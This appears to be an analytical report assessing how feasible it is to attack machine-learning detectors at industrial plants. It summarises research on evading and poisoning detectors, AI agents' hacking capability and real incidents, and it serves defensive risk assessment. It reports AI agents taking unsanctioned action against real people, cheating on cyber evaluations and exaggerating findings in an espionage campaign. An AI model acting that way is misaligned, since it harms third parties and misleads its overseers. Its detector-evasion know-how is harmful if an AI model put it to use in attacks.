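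An attacker who controls only a few sensors cannot use the simplest form of concealment, replaying old data. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, found that a replay increased the number of alarms if the attacker controlled less than 95% of the features. The detector detects the mismatch between old and current readings, for example between yesterday's flow and today's pressure. The attacker in the compressor replay described earlier would therefore need to control almost every reading that the detector uses.

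Erba and colleagues then designed two attacks that change only some readings and keep them consistent with the rest, using physical relationships learned from the system's data. Their black-box attacks worked against three types of neural network, so the attacker did not need to know which type the plant used. They also ran the attacks in real time on an industrial testbed, which shows that an attacker who is already in position can solve the timing problem.

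In these experiments, the false readings have to fool only the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, considered a harder case, in which the controller and the detector receive the same readings. A false tank level must then be wrong enough to make the controller overfill the tank but plausible enough not to trigger the detector. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and tried to disguise 18 of the SWaT attacks. The attacker could escape detection only by giving up the intended physical effect. The skill required at a real plant thus depends partly on where the detector gets its data. If the data comes from the historian, an intruder can alter the readings there and fool the detector without affecting the controller.

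### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, tested an attack on a physical testbed that pumps liquids from two reservoirs into a mixing tank and is run by a standard industrial controller. The attack delays selected messages between the controller and the valves and sensors, so that the valves act slightly late. Over time, this makes the valves wear out sooner and the mixture less accurate. One program chooses when to attack and for how long, and another chooses which messages to delay. Both learned by trial and error from a reward that rose with the disturbance they caused and fell with the chance of detection. In validation runs, the setting chosen for the main experiments cut throughput by 4.1% and made the equipment cycle 7.9% more often.

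Five neural-network detectors watched the system. Against crude random delays, their recall was between 0.84 and 0.99. Against the trained attack, it depended on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall |
|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.69–0.70 |
| Grey-box | 0.28–0.60 |
| White-box | below 0.003 |

The black-box result is worse for the defender than it looks. Precision was only about 0.51, so nearly half of the alarms were false, and operators who get that many false alarms may stop responding to real ones.

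Knowledge of the detector clearly matters to this attacker, but the attacker in the experiment also starts with large advantages. Even the black-box attacker has already taken over the controller, the unit that connects it to the valves and sensors, or the link between the two. The two programs were trained against detectors in a simulation that closely matched the testbed, then tested against new detectors under changed conditions. An outsider would first have to build that simulation, which would require detailed knowledge of the process.

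Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to transfer best to batch processes such as blending and dosing, where normal variation can hide small delays. Even a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable in fast control and safety loops, so a gas compressor would probably be a harder target than a mixing tank.

Poisoning can take less machine-learning skill. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 kinds of anomaly detector on SWaT data that was supposed to show only normal operation. They mixed attack records into this data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data. Their grey-box attacker knows the features and the general training method, and can change the training data but not the separate data used to set the alarm threshold.

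With 1% of randomly chosen attack records, the F1 score of the best detector, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. The scores of three detectors that compare each reading with its neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. Four others, including some of the simplest, lost no more than 0.07 in any test. Adding random noise to normal records did little harm to any of them.

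The attacker in this experiment does not need to calculate anything about the model. Most of the detectors drew on a pool of about 277,000 readings taken one second apart, so 1% is about 46 minutes of data. The hard part is getting write access to the archive and finding suitable records, since most plants have no recordings of attacks on themselves. Ozbek and colleagues supplied these records for the test and do not assume a real attacker would have them. A careless employee could do similar damage by filing an hour of faulty operation as normal.

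The experiment may exaggerate the losses. For most of the detectors, the data was split at random into training and test sets, so readings taken seconds apart during the same attack could end up in both. A detector that looks for close neighbours would then often find an injected reading close to the one it was testing. A real attacker would have to insert data resembling the specific attack they planned to carry out later. But an intruder who can write to the archive could probably corrupt the threshold data too, which would leave the plant worse off.

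In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) poisoned detectors differently, by swapping the labels "attack" and "benign" in training data from a simulated chlorination process. The loss of accuracy varied between algorithms. This attack works only on models that learn from labelled examples, and the example plant's anomaly detector does not learn this way.

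### Does laboratory success carry over?

An experiment's success rate applies only if its assumptions hold. Suppose that a white-box attack evades a detector 99% of the time, that an outsider has a 5% chance of reaching the control network, and that an outsider who gets there has a 10% chance of obtaining the model. The chance of completing all three steps is about 0.5%. Research papers usually report only the first of these probabilities. Methods such as FRAME share this weakness because they take their success rates from published attacks.

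Researchers often have good reasons to assume a strong attacker. Mustafa and colleagues assume someone who knows how the water plant behaves, and their attack method requires complete knowledge of the target model. They wanted adversarial examples for training better detectors, and a detector that withstands a strong attacker should also withstand weaker ones. Their result can mislead readers who treat it as a forecast of real attacks.

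*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) makes the most thorough case against such forecasts. It concerns network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic instead of sensor readings. The paper is a draft based on original experiments and a review of research since 2022.

An intrusion detector computes features from network traffic, such as how long a connection lasts and how large its packets are, and gives these numbers to a model. The main objection to most research attacks is that they edit the numbers directly. A real attacker can only send packets, and must find packets that produce the desired numbers. The features constrain one another; for example, a connection cannot last longer while the gaps between its packets all shrink. Some features also depend on how the victim's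 computer replies, which the attacker does not control. The altered packets must remain valid and still do the harm the attacker intended, and much of the research never checks this.

The attacker also gets no feedback, because an intrusion detector reports to the security team, not to the sender of the traffic. Some researchers assume an attacker who has broken into the detector and can read its output. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that this is no longer a machine-learning problem, because such an attacker could find a working change to the traffic by trial and error, without advanced mathematics.

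ElShehaby and Matrawy tested the effect of retraining on three intrusion detectors that they built from a public dataset of network traffic. The attacks used full knowledge of the model to find the most damaging changes, and all three detectors lost much of their accuracy when the attacks were based on the current model. After a single daily retraining, accuracy and F1 under attacks based on the previous day's model were back above 90%, although the retraining data contained no adversarial examples. However, the test covered only three days, and they note that an update can also make a detector vulnerable to changes it used to resist.

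However, an attacker may not need to know anything about the model to evade it. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves discuss a 2024 study by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, in which infected computers inside an organisation add random padding to their packets. The padding requires no knowledge of the detector and no feedback, and it does not stop the attack from working. In a later draft, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), they call such blind changes the most practical kind of attack.

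Blind changes are easy to make, but they work against only some models and can make malicious traffic easier to detect. The attacker cannot tell whether a change has worked until somebody responds. A criminal who tries the same change on hundreds of companies can accept that risk, but someone who has spent months getting into one gas plant has more to lose. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because precise evasion takes skill and information that few outsiders have, while many people can attempt imprecise evasion, which often fails.

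The other routes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider most practical also have problems. An attacker might infer the detector's behaviour from side effects such as response times, but these also vary with network load, and observing them for long enough increases the risk of discovery. Another published attack needs half of the target's training data to train a substitute model.

These arguments apply only partly to a detector that monitors a physical process. Such a detector often takes sensor readings as inputs, so a false pressure reading directly changes what the model receives. Physical relationships between readings limit the attacker much as the rules of network traffic do, but Erba and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn these relationships. The attack by Pasikhani and colleagues also avoids the main objection, since it delayed real messages on real equipment. An intruder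 on the control network might get some feedback if the detector's alarms travel over the same network.

Retraining probably protects a plant less than it protected the intrusion detectors. A compressor's behaviour may change little from month to month, so an attacker's old copy of its detector could stay useful for longer. Each retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the model, so a plant that retrains more often to make evasion harder needs to check its training data more carefully.

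The skill required also depends on the model's design. In their later draft, elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector and found that networks with fewer layers were generally harder to fool. Reducing the number of features also helped, up to a point. Under the strongest attack they tried, fewer than 30% of adversarial examples fooled a network with one hidden layer and 30 features, compared with more than half for larger networks trained to resist such attacks. Part of the advantage came from a property that makes it harder for an attacker's algorithm to calculate how to change the input. That property may not stop an attacker who changes inputs at random.

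### Scoring the effort

Attack potential is a single score that combines most parts of the skill requirement. The usual source is ISO/IEC 18045, an international standard that evaluators use to certify the security of IT products. The evaluator scores five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
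| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

"Multiple experts" means that different steps need experts from different fields. A company shares restricted information with partners under a confidentiality agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and limits critical information to a few people. The window of opportunity reflects how much access the attacker needs and how hard that access is to get unnoticed. Less than a day of access counts as easy, less than a month as moderate, and a month or more as difficult. If there is no sufficient opportunity, the standard treats the attack as impossible, whatever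 the other scores.

A total below 10 means an attack needs only basic attack potential. A total of 10 to 13 means it needs "enhanced-basic" potential, 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high".

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, uses the same five factors and nearly the same points, but converts the total into a feasibility rating: high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low from 25. It also has fewer levels for time. An attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points, and the next level, up to six months, gets 17. An attack that takes six weeks gets 17 points for time under ISO/SAE 21434 but 7 under the other standard, so an assessor should name the standard behind a score.

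### Two attacks on the example plant

In the first case, an outsider with no access wants to keep the anomaly detector silent for an hour while a compressor runs outside its normal range. In the second, an engineer at the maintenance model's supplier, who prepares the plant's data for the monthly retraining, wants the model to miss one type of wear. The scores are judgements about an invented plant, and both standards give the same totals.

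| Factor | Evasion by an outsider | Poisoning by a supplier's insider |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 |
| Expertise | 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 18 |
| ISO/IEC 18045 | Beyond high | Moderate |
| ISO/SAE 21434 feasibility | Very low | Medium |

The outsider needs perhaps six months to break in, record the process, build a substitute detector and practise on it. The work requires an intruder, a process engineer and a machine-learning specialist. Only the team that runs the detector knows its inputs and thresholds. The attacker must stay on the control network for more than a month and needs some industrial control equipment to practise on.

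Elapsed time adds the most points to this score, followed by the window of opportunity. Together they contribute 27 points, enough for the highest band, and both reflect the difficulty of getting into the control network and staying there. Machine-learning expertise matters surprisingly little. If a tool did the machine-learning work and a merely proficient attacker could do the rest, the total would fall by only 5 points, to 41, or further if the tool also saved time.

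The score changes if the intruder is already on the control network and adjusts the readings crudely until the alarm clears. An assessor might then give 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 4 for the window of opportunity and none for equipment. The total is 17, which is "moderate". This score covers only the effort needed after reaching the control network, so a likelihood based on it must also include the chance that an intruder gets onto the network.

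The supplier's engineer can finish the attack within one retraining cycle on a work computer, and already handles the data every month. Ruining the model's accuracy might take only a proficient person, but hiding a single type of wear while keeping the other predictions correct takes an expert. Knowledge of the target adds the most to this score, 7 of the 18 points, because only the supplier's team knows the details of the data and the training procedure.

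The engineer already has that knowledge. The standard rates how closely the supplier guards the information, which reasonably measures the obstacle for an outsider but overstates it for an insider. If the assessor gives no points for knowledge the attacker already has, the total falls to 11, expertise becomes its largest component, and the feasibility rises from medium to high. An assessment should state which convention it follows, since the choice changes the feasibility rating.

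For attacks on models, the method may also greatly understate how hard it is to assemble a team of three professions, because "multiple experts" scores only 2 points more than a single expert. Like NIST's ratings, the points only rank attacks. The scores above leave out the barriers because neither attack, as defined, has to defeat the shutdown system. An attack meant to destroy the compressor would have to defeat it, and needs a separate score.

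An attack-potential score measures the effort an attack takes, not whether anyone would choose it over a simpler way to stop a compressor. The score is still useful for comparing defences. If the supplier required a second person to approve each month's training data, the engineer would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, and an assessor might change the window-of-opportunity rating from easy to difficult. That would add 9 points to the score, nearly twice as many as the outsider's attack loses when a tool does the machine-learning work.

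## Do AI tools lower the skill required?

AI tools can replace some of the skills an attack needs but not others, and their effect differs between machine-learning expertise, intrusion expertise and knowledge of the industrial process. The most important tools here are agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code, then uses the results to select the next step.

### Machine-learning expertise

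*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break defences meant to protect image classifiers against evasion, a task that machine-learning security researchers do for a living. Of its 75 defences, 51 use the original, often messy research code. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course, which rewrote known defences so that students could analyse them easily.

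For each defence, the agent can have the source code, the paper that describes it, a working copy of the model and 1,000 images. It has to alter the images so that the model misclassifies them, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. For colour photographs, the limit is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The defence counts as broken if

accuracy on altered images < ½ × accuracy on original images

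so a model that classifies 90% of the originals correctly has to fall below 45%. The agent may try as often as it likes.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four steps: run the defended model, rewrite it so that the effect of each pixel on the output can be calculated, use that calculation to make one small change to the image, and repeat this until the model fails. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the whole attack for 11. In half of the 40 failures, the agent could not get the code to run in a usable form, so it never began the attack.

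The final version of the paper, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, added a newer model and a combination of several agents.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. In the earlier version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated release of a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old release did not have. Industrial software is often old too, so a similar problem could slow an attack on a plant.

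These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents produced attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although new ideas were rare.

An attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model. But the agent started with everything a white-box attacker has, including unlimited practice on a working copy. An outsider attacking the example gas plant would first have to steal the detector or build a substitute. The agent could also change any pixel, whereas false compressor readings have to be physically plausible. Some of the expertise still came from leading researchers in the field, who designed the agent and chose its four steps, so a novice benefits from such an agent only once somebody else has built and shared it.

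The supplier's engineer from the poisoning example is better placed to benefit, because they already have the code and data. If an agent let a merely proficient engineer do an expert's work, the attack-potential score would fall from 18 to 15, which is still "moderate". If the assessor gives no points for knowledge the engineer already has, the same change would lower the score from 11 to 8, and the attack would need only "basic" potential. This is an extrapolation, since AutoAdvExBench tests evasion, not poisoning.

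### Intrusion expertise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' intrusion skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

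In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on the corporate range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so this failure does not show that it cannot attack industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished both ranges.

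| Model | Reported (2026) | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

If the ten attempts were independent, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may depend on shortcuts that would not exist on a real network.

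AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate the longest task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, although AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and cannot tell whether progress has become permanently faster. A judgement about attackers' intrusion skills can therefore go out of date within months, though a sixfold increase in task length doesn't make an attack six times as likely.

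The ranges leave out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. No defenders are watching, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. On the example plant's control network, a model that fails in seven out of ten attempts might reveal the intruder on its first attempt.

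The results from both ranges bear only on the chance that an attacker reaches a machine-learning model, because neither range tests an attack on the model itself. The maintenance model's training data passes through the supplier's cloud, which is more like a corporate network than a gas plant is. If the supplier is small and poorly defended, AI tools have probably made that route easier. Reaching the compressor detector still requires crossing into the plant's OT, and Cooling Tower is the only evidence here about that step.

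Companies such as Anthropic can watch for misuse of their models and close an attacker's account, but these controls don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that their safeguards barely hindered the tests. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

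AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested a newer model for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the corporate range in one of ten attempts, and its developer, Moonshot AI, later released the weights, according to TechInformed. The model was much weaker at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder reports that it achieved no full exploits, while the leading US models achieved them in 20 of 41 tasks. So skills that only closed models have today may reach unmonitored attackers within a year, though the delay could vary by skill.

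### AI in recorded intrusions

Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign against about 30 organisations gives the most detailed public account of an attacker using an agent. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The group mostly used common, freely available hacking tools, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

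The campaign shows that an agent can save a skilled group a lot of work. It is weaker evidence about novices, because the group chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and could recognise a false result. Anthropic discovered the campaign on its own service, which it could not have done if the group had used an open-weight model.

The evidence from operational technology is more modest. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group known for attacking controllers at water utilities, had asked ChatGPT about industrial devices and their default passwords. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the group little it could not have found with ordinary tools. In 2026, the industrial security company Dragos described an intruder who used Claude to attack Mexican government bodies and a water utility in Monterrey. Claude identified a server connected to the utility's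 industrial systems as a valuable target. Attempts to guess the server's password failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the control systems.

In both cases AI helped with finding a target, an early part of the work. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, argues that this is typical. He writes that AI speeds up familiar stages of attacks on OT, such as researching a site from manuals and job adverts or writing a believable message about a firmware update, but adds no new categories of attack. He also simulated an AI-assisted attack on a small factory 1,000 times. The attack reached the physical process in 24.7% of runs against fixed defences and 3.3% against defences that adapted to warning signs. The simulation compared defences against the same attack, so it does not measure how much of the attacker's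 success came from AI.

### Process expertise

The standard sceptical view, which predates language-model agents, is that machine learning will make good attackers better without helping unsophisticated ones. Cary and Cebul (2020) made this prediction in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that attackers need what they call process comprehension, a nearly complete understanding of the target's industrial system. To burst a pipeline, for example, an attacker has to know how much pressure it can take, which pumps feed the targeted section, how to command them and which safety features could prevent the burst. Some attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a network before acting.

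Cary and Cebul thought machine learning could shorten this work. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model of a water-treatment testbed using only data from its historian. They tried random combinations of settings on the model and found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real testbed, although it lacked the mechanical protection that might have prevented the damage. An attacker with such a model could rehearse in private and make fewer mistakes during the attack.

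Even capable groups have made mistakes that spoiled their attacks. In 2017, attackers got into the safety system of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but an error in their malware put the system into a fail-safe state and shut the plant down. Without that error, they might have caused physical damage.

But an attacker who wants to rehearse this way must still steal the historian's data, put malicious code in the right place and handle the industrial protocols. Building the model takes additional skill. Cary and Cebul concluded that only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit.

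Part of that reasoning no longer holds. In 2020 an attacker had to build the machine-learning tools, but can now rent or download a general model that writes code and reads manuals. AutoAdvExBench and AISI's ranges show such models doing work that once required a specialist. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, carrying an attack through to industrial equipment in a simulation without defenders.

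How far AI tools can replace process expertise depends on the kind of expertise. General engineering knowledge, such as how a compressor behaves under load, is in textbooks that language models have learned from. An agent could explain to a novice why discharge pressure and temperature should rise together. Textbooks don't cover knowledge of a particular site, such as the detector's alarm threshold or why the night shift always runs one machine a little harder. Even two factories that make the same product may have quite different control systems, as Cary and Cebul point out. An attacker gets site knowledge from the plant's own data and documents, or from somebody who works there.

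The message-delaying attack by Pasikhani and colleagues supports this division. Their programs planned the attack without a person but still needed data about the process. CSET's claim therefore still seems right for precise, concealed damage to one plant. It is too strong for intrusions through a badly defended supplier and for crude false readings, because a less skilled attacker can now get further with these than in 2020.

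### From capability to use

Attackers may not adopt a tool that performs well in tests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that a benchmark identifies something harmful a model could do and gives partial evidence about how often it might happen. The frequency also depends on whether the tool saves money, lets an attacker reach many victims at once, requires little expertise and gets past existing defences. The harm depends on who adopts the tool and what they could do without it.

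Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models had made fluent emails easy to produce and ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. An independent monitoring group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they allow that adoption may be slow.

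When an attack takes several steps, the effect of an AI tool depends on which steps the attacker would probably fail without it. In the earlier white-box example, an outsider had about a 0.5% chance of reaching the control network, obtaining the model and evading it. A perfect evasion tool would leave that figure almost unchanged, because the evasion step already worked 99% of the time. A tool that doubled the chance of reaching the network would double the result to about 1%. The evasion tool would help an unskilled intruder much more if they already had a copy of the model but could rarely evade it on their own.

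Unreliable AI tools can limit attackers too. An attacker with only one chance at a plant may not trust a tool that makes up passwords. Agents can also exceed their instructions. AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The phishing figures are now old, and Anthropic reported the espionage campaign ten months after Lukošiūtė and Swanda made their argument. That campaign met several of their conditions for adoption, since the agent saved labour and let a small team pursue about 30 targets. Their argument is a good reason not to use a benchmark score as a probability in an estimate, but it doesn't justify assuming that attackers won't use the tools.

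### Which terms of the estimate should change

For an estimate made in 2026, the evidence supports different adjustments to different terms.

| Term | Adjustment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of access through a weakly defended supplier or office network | Raise | Completed range attacks and the 2025 espionage campaign |
| Chance of access to a monitored control network | Raise slightly, with a wider range | Three completed attacks on Cooling Tower, without defenders |
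| Machine-learning expertise needed by someone who has the model | Lower | AutoAdvExBench |
| General process expertise needed | Lower slightly | Agents can read and explain technical documents |
| Knowledge of the particular plant needed | Leave unchanged | Agents cannot supply data that the attacker has not obtained |
| Time needed | Lower | Agents do much of the labour in an intrusion |

Even generous adjustments for AI tools do not make the hardest attacks easy. The outsider who wanted to silence the compressor detector scored 46 for attack potential. If AI tools cut the work from six months to one, let one proficient person replace the team of experts, and kept the time on the control network below a month, the score would fall to 22. That would raise the feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434 from "very low" to "low". Most of the reduction comes from time and the window of opportunity, not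 from expertise.

The number of attempts is harder to adjust. In the simple model of an attacker's choice, AI makes an attack easier to attempt and may raise the attacker's expected chance of success, so more people should find an attack worthwhile. But the same tools also make ransomware and ordinary sabotage easier, and attackers may choose these instead of attacking the machine-learning model. If the chance of an intrusion doubles but the share of intruders who go on to attack the machine-learning model halves, the likelihood of such an attack stays the same.

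## Who would want to attack an industry's AI, and why?

An attacker who can break into a plant will target its machine-learning model only if doing so serves their goal better than attacking something else there. For most attackers, stopping a machine or stealing a file is enough, and they can do either without attacking a model.

### States

States attack industrial systems to gather intelligence, to prepare access for later use, or to cause damage. They can hire specialists in several fields and wait for months, as the outsider's attack on the compressor detector would require. Havtil, the offshore safety regulator, summarises three national assessments for 2026 in *The threat assessment for Norwegian petroleum activities*. The summary lists mapping, influence and the use of proxies as the most likely foreign activities, and treats sabotage as possible.

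A stolen model would help a spy learn how a plant normally runs and let a saboteur rehearse an attack. During the sabotage, attacking the model mainly helps to hide it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, shows why a state might want to do so. According to Chatham House, the worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin faster until they were damaged, and the alleged attackers were Israel and the US. Stuxnet also replayed recordings of normal readings, so operators saw nothing wrong. Replaying only some readings can set off an anomaly detector, so a modern version of Stuxnet might need to craft readings that fool the detector.

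### The attack on Poland's energy systems

Most state sabotage does not need that much concealment. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, compares the attacks to arson.

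At the farms, the attackers got in through firewalls that were open to the internet and did not require a second login factor. They then used default passwords to take control of the equipment that connects each farm to the grid operator. They installed corrupted firmware that made one make of controller restart endlessly, and they deleted the files on another make. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

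At the large heat and power plant, CERT Polska found signs of intruders stealing information and passwords as early as March, though it could not fully confirm that they were the same people who attacked in December. The December attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines by watching decoy files for changes. ESET, a Slovak security company whose product was running on the targeted machines, found that the attackers modified the wiper slightly and tried again twice that day.

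A fourth target became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had moved from a wind farm through a private mobile network to a smaller heat and power plant, where a controller still had its default password. They explored the plant's network for a week, then switched several Siemens controllers to STOP and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system. The plant's staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance. They reloaded the controllers from backups, and no customers lost heat.

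None of the steps CERT Polska describes exploited a machine-learning model, though the attackers probably used a language model to write part of the wiper deployed at the manufacturing company. They wanted to cause immediate destruction during a cold spell, and default passwords gave them enough access to do much of it.

Investigators disagreed about which Russian service was responsible. ESET attributed the wiper, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a group commonly linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The wiper and its method of distribution resembled those in earlier Sandworm attacks, and the group had spied on Polish energy companies before. But ESET also noted that Sandworm had usually hidden or disguised its operations in Poland, which counts against the attribution. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Dragos attributed the attack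 with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

CERT Polska considered the similarities between the wipers too general to identify anyone. It found that the hacked servers and routers the attackers used, and the traffic between them, largely matched published descriptions of the network of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which is linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In July 2026, the British government and EU member states also attributed the attack to the FSB, specifically its Centre 16, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*.

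Both findings could be partly right. ESET could not see how the attackers first got in and notes that another group may have prepared their access. An assessor can therefore be more confident that Russia was responsible than that a particular Russian service carried out a given stage.

The British statement also says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar number for the large plant's heat customers, and says that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. An assessor who uses the attack as evidence of what sabotage can achieve should distinguish its possible effect on heating from its possible effect on the electricity supply.

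### Criminals

Criminal gangs want money, and the larger ones can buy stolen passwords and hire specialists. In May 2021, the DarkSide gang encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The gang did not have to touch the equipment that moved the fuel, because the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid about $4.4 million.

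Poisoning a model would be a poor way to extort a ransom. A victim can see at once that its computers are encrypted, but it would need proof that somebody had corrupted its maintenance predictions. It could also switch the model off and return to fixed service intervals while it retrained the model. Stealing a valuable process model and threatening to publish it would be closer to what ransomware gangs already do, but a gang with access to the server could copy the file without using an adversarial machine-learning attack.

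Criminals may still account for most attacks on industry. Computer Weekly's *Norway braced for foreign AI cyber attacks on vital petroleum computing* reports that the security company DNV Cyber tracked 21 incidents in Norway in 2025 and found that criminals were behind most of them. Holyrood, however, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75% were linked to hostile states. The two counts cover different countries and different kinds of organisation, so neither gives a general ratio of criminals to states.

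### Political groups

Politically motivated groups usually want attention, and many have modest resources. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt. A video of the dam's control panel appeared online, and the head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers and said they wanted to spread fear.

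A group seeking publicity would get a better video from an open valve than from a detector that has failed to raise an alarm. Of the example plant's three models, the language-model assistant would suit such a group best, because a screenshot of it giving dangerous advice would be easy to publish. The group would need to get a document into the assistant's library and then see the answer, so even this attack is harder than defacing the company's website.

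A group that looks like a few volunteers may have a state's money and tools, so a group's public image is a poor guide to its resources. In *Cyber / Russia*, a 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU accused Russia of using criminals, self-described activists and private companies alongside its intelligence services. A state may use such groups to avoid blame.

### Insiders and competitors

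Insiders may want revenge or money, or may be acting under threat. They often have little money and no team, but they already have access and know the process. The classic industrial case is Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia. After the local council turned him down for a job in 2000, he used a radio and stolen equipment to send commands to pumping stations, releasing hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage.

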